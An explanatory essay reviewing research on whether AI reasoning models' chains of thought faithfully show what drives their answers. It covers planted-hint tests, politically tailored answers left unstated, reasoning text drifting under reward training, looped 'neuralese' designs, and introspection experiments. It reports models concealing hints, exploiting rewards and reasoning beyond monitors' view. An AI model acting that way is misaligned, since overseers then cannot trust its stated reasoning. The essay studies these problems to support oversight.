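Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that OpenAI accidentally graded chains of thought in some training of its recent models, because the programs that scored the models' work had access to them. Anthropic had made the same mistake. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which gave evidence that the reasoning had not become less useful to readers.

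### A question with a planted hint

Researchers can test faithfulness without looking inside a model:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that favours a particular wrong answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the model acknowledges the hint in its chain of thought.

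Suppose a model answers B without the hint and C with it, and supports C with three paragraphs of chemistry that never mention the professor. This explanation leaves out what changed the answer, even though the chemistry may sound convincing.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* made this test well known. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the study found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones. A model that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

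Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models, using 498 questions. The models switched to an answer suggested by a written hint 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it had little to do with a model's size. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged |
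|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert favours this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

Young's acknowledgement rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure for the same model. But Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and DeepSeek may have updated the model in the meantime, so these figures don't show that models became more faithful after 2025. Judging the same 10,276 cases in a different way also raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. It is safer to compare models within one study than to compare results from different studies.

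The third step of the test can also go wrong, because a model may change its answer for some other reason and land on the hinted one by chance. The test would then count the model as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint. Young limited this problem by using settings meant to make answers repeatable, but asked each question without a hint only once.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than a second, and yes again when asked whether the second is longer than the first, giving a different argument each time. In that case, at least one of the arguments probably didn't determine its answer. Reasoning models did better than other models on such tests, though not perfectly.

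### Hints that arrive through tools

Models increasingly work as agents that search email and read files, so what influences them may not be in the question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…*, tested 15 openly available models, including several from 2026. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling refugees. The material given to the model either stated whether the user was liberal or conservative or let the model infer it from emails or browsing history. This material appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool, such as an email search.

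Gema and colleagues set a stricter standard than Young by requiring the model to write that it was tailoring its answer to the user's politics, not just mention them. All 15 models did this less often when the information came through a tool than when it came in the message, and less often when they had to infer it. The gap between message and tool was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. A related gap appeared in how often models tailored an answer without saying so. Telling models to name their sources narrowed this gap for seven models but widened it for four.

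The researchers then had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, judge whether each answer had been tailored. Given both the answer and the chain of thought, it had an AUC between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing. Including the chain of thought raised the AUC by at most 0.02, and including it made no detectable difference when the information came through a tool.

This looks inconsistent with OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which found reading the chain of thought far more useful than reading only actions and answers. But OpenAI was measuring *monitorability*, how well a reader can predict something about a model's behaviour, and reasoning can leave out some causes and still help with that prediction. Even OpenAI found very low monitorability on one test, of reasoning that aims to please the user. This is probably because a model that cheats on a programming problem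 may need to work out how, and some of that work will appear in the text, while leaning towards the user's opinion takes no long calculation.

### Does training by reward make the text unreadable?

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to rewarded answers. If the reward depends only on the answer, nothing directly encourages the model to write its reasoning clearly. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason this way, mixed English with Chinese. Its builders could make the text more readable by penalising the mixing, but performance fell. A passage of GPT-5's reasoning that METR uncovered includes "But forging above" and "Ear illusions". Such text may still help the model. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) cites a study in which removing the illegible parts made models considerably less accurate.

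Sullivan and Koller prove that training by reward sets no limit on how far a model's writing can drift from human language, whereas training a model to imitate fixed examples does. They measure the drift on a given problem by

drift = sum over all texts of P(text) × log₂(P(text) ÷ M(text))

where P is the probability that a person would write the text and M the probability that the model would. The text includes the final answer.

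They also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can earn, and conclude that builders may have to accept less readable reasoning to make progress. The theorem is correct, but this measure of drift rises with accuracy as well as with strange language. Suppose people get a problem right 90% of the time, and a model words its right and wrong answers exactly as people do. Its drift is about 0.5 bits if it errs once in a thousand tries, and about 1.5 bits if it errs once in a million. Drift keeps growing as errors become rarer, even though every sentence is plain English.

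Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a change in the answers alone can produce the drift. But they argue that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that kept writing like people would be attaching right answers to wrong reasoning, so its words must have changed meaning. The model might instead write correct reasoning that people rarely think of but can still follow. The one-page proof of Erdős problem 1196 is an example of such reasoning.

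Their experiment is better evidence that reasoning can become harder to read in practice. They trained three small models on school word problems, either by imitating worked solutions or by reward. Then they cut each chain of thought short at various points and asked other models to guess the original model's answer without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning of the reward-trained versions was harder to follow. For Qwen, there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer.

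Sullivan and Koller infer that a model's language drifts when training forces it to find new methods. If so, its text is most likely to become unreadable on tasks that people handle badly and the model succeeds at by reasoning in a new way. But they tested only three models on one set of problems, and the readers were also small models, not people.

Results from larger models are mixed. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that monitorability had risen early in two of its largest reinforcement-learning runs and had not materially fallen by the end. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that such early gains depend heavily on the training data, especially its variety. But in its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that monitorability fell from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Astra's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability"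 has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

The way builders train a model can affect how easily its written reasoning can be monitored. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained the openly available model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, as companies do to save money. They had another model rate the text for legibility and for *coverage*, meaning how much of the necessary reasoning it contains. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) had proposed both measures. On difficult science questions, the combined score fell from 3.79 out of 4 to 3.48.

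Anwar and colleagues then rewarded the model for reasoning that made its own answer easier to predict. For each question they sampled several chains of thought and several answers, and compared two probabilities:

reward = log(probability of the answer after its own chain of thought) − log(average probability of that answer after all the sampled chains)

The training gave no reward for a chain of thought that would fit any answer equally well, and it penalized the model for giving old words private new meanings. It restored 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the savings in length. It makes the text more informative about the answer, but not necessarily a true account of what caused the answer.

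### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

OpenAI also changed the design of Astra. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…* that part of Astra is a *looped transformer*, which runs the same block of layers several times before producing the next token. Each loop passes its results to the next as lists of numbers, which some researchers call "neuralese". Looping saves money because a model can do more computation with the same weights.

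Looping a model's layers also weakens the argument for readable reasoning. A 60-layer model that runs every layer twice can take about 120 steps before it has to write anything, so fewer problems will force it to use text. But Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, points out that making an ordinary model larger has the same effect, and that looping doesn't suppress the chain of thought. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He agreed that readable reasoning is fragile and getting worse, but for reasons that don't depend on the new design.

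The larger worry is that other companies will use more loops. An experimental model called Huginn trained with an average of 32 loops and could run with 64. A larger model, Loopie, uses only two, so running many loops may not be worth the extra computation at scale. A limit on loops protects the readability of a model's reasoning only if its internal numbers can't carry over from one token to the next. In some proposed designs, the lower layers receive the higher layers' results for earlier tokens, which would let a long calculation continue across tokens without being written in words. OpenAI hasn't published enough about Astra for outsiders to check whether its design allows this.

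If a model did all its reasoning in numbers, no person could follow the steps, a condition Humphreys described as essential opacity. Builders would then depend on interpretability tools or on asking the model how it reasoned.

### Asking a model to notice an inserted concept

When a model describes its own state, it may just be repeating the sort of thing people write about themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic describes a way to check. To get a pattern that represents bread, for example, Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity as it responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey then added such patterns to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

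A trial counted as a success only if the model wrote coherently, reported a thought before naming the word, and named the word correctly. The order matters because a model that has just written "bread" for no reason could infer from its own text that something was wrong.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best. Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when the pattern was added at the best strength and in the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without a pattern, though with so few trials the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Adding the patterns did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, so they didn't just make it more inclined to say yes in general.

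If a pattern is present in 50 of 100 trials, and the model correctly identifies it in ten and says no in the rest, every yes will be right but 40 of its 90 noes will be wrong. Its yes is therefore much better evidence than its no. Sometimes the model denies detecting a pattern but still mentions the concept, as when Opus 4.1 was given the pattern for "ocean", said it detected nothing, and wrote that the ocean remained calm.

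Other models did worse. Versions trained to avoid refusing requests sometimes raised many false alarms, and models that had only learned to predict text did no better than chance. The test also depends on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. The follow-up *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a prompt that also tells the model that half the trials are controls.

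In another experiment, the researchers replaced the model's answer with "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as intended if the researchers had added the pattern for bread to its activity beforehand. Its reply about intent therefore depended partly on its earlier activity, which means the researchers could give it a false memory of an intention.

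Under Lindsey's definition of introspection, a model's report must be accurate and must depend, by an internal route, on the state it describes. The model must also register the state as its own before describing it, but Lindsey has only indirect evidence that this happens. The mechanism may be shallow. Noticing a single concept is also much easier than explaining a calculation, and nothing in these experiments suggests that Claude could report the two paths it used to add 36 and 59.

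### People misreport their reasons too

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. They reviewed studies in which people were unaware of something that had strongly influenced them, or unaware that it had influenced them. In one study, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. According to the abstract, quoted in *The limits of introspection*, people base such reports on "implicit" theories about causes. In effect, they guess what would plausibly have led someone to act as they did.

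Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. They then used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had picked it. Many didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for a choice they had never made. Those reasons differed very little from the ones people gave for their real choices.

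Nisbett and Wilson's critics Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon were less pessimistic. They thought that what people say aloud while solving a problem can be good evidence, even if their later explanations are not. Hurlburt's *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (1990) treats the dispute as typical of the field. The same distinction is useful for models. A chain of thought resembles thinking aloud, while Claude's account of its sum was a later explanation. By a rough keyword count, models in Young's study referred to the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only about 28.6% of their final answers. But the hint experiments show that models also leave important causes out of their chains of thought.

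An unfaithful explanation doesn't prove that a model is lying or can't reason, just as the shoppers' answers don't prove that they were lying or couldn't reason. Holding a machine to a standard of self-knowledge that people fail to meet would be a form of anthropocentric bias.

It doesn't justify relying on the explanations. A person's guess about the causes of her own behaviour has a fair chance of being right, because it draws on experience of minds like hers. A model that learned to explain itself from human writing will tend to give the reasons a person would have had. These are most likely to be wrong where its methods are least like ours, as when Claude claimed to have carried the one. The Indian teenager who multiplies eight-digit numbers in his head was more accurate when he said he couldn't explain how he does it.

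Builders also have less excuse than psychologists for taking an explanation on trust. They can ask a model the same question a thousand times, with and without the hint, and compare the reasons it gives with what actually changed its answer. Psychologists can't repeat a test this way, because a shopper who has already compared the stockings will remember them when she sees them in a different order.
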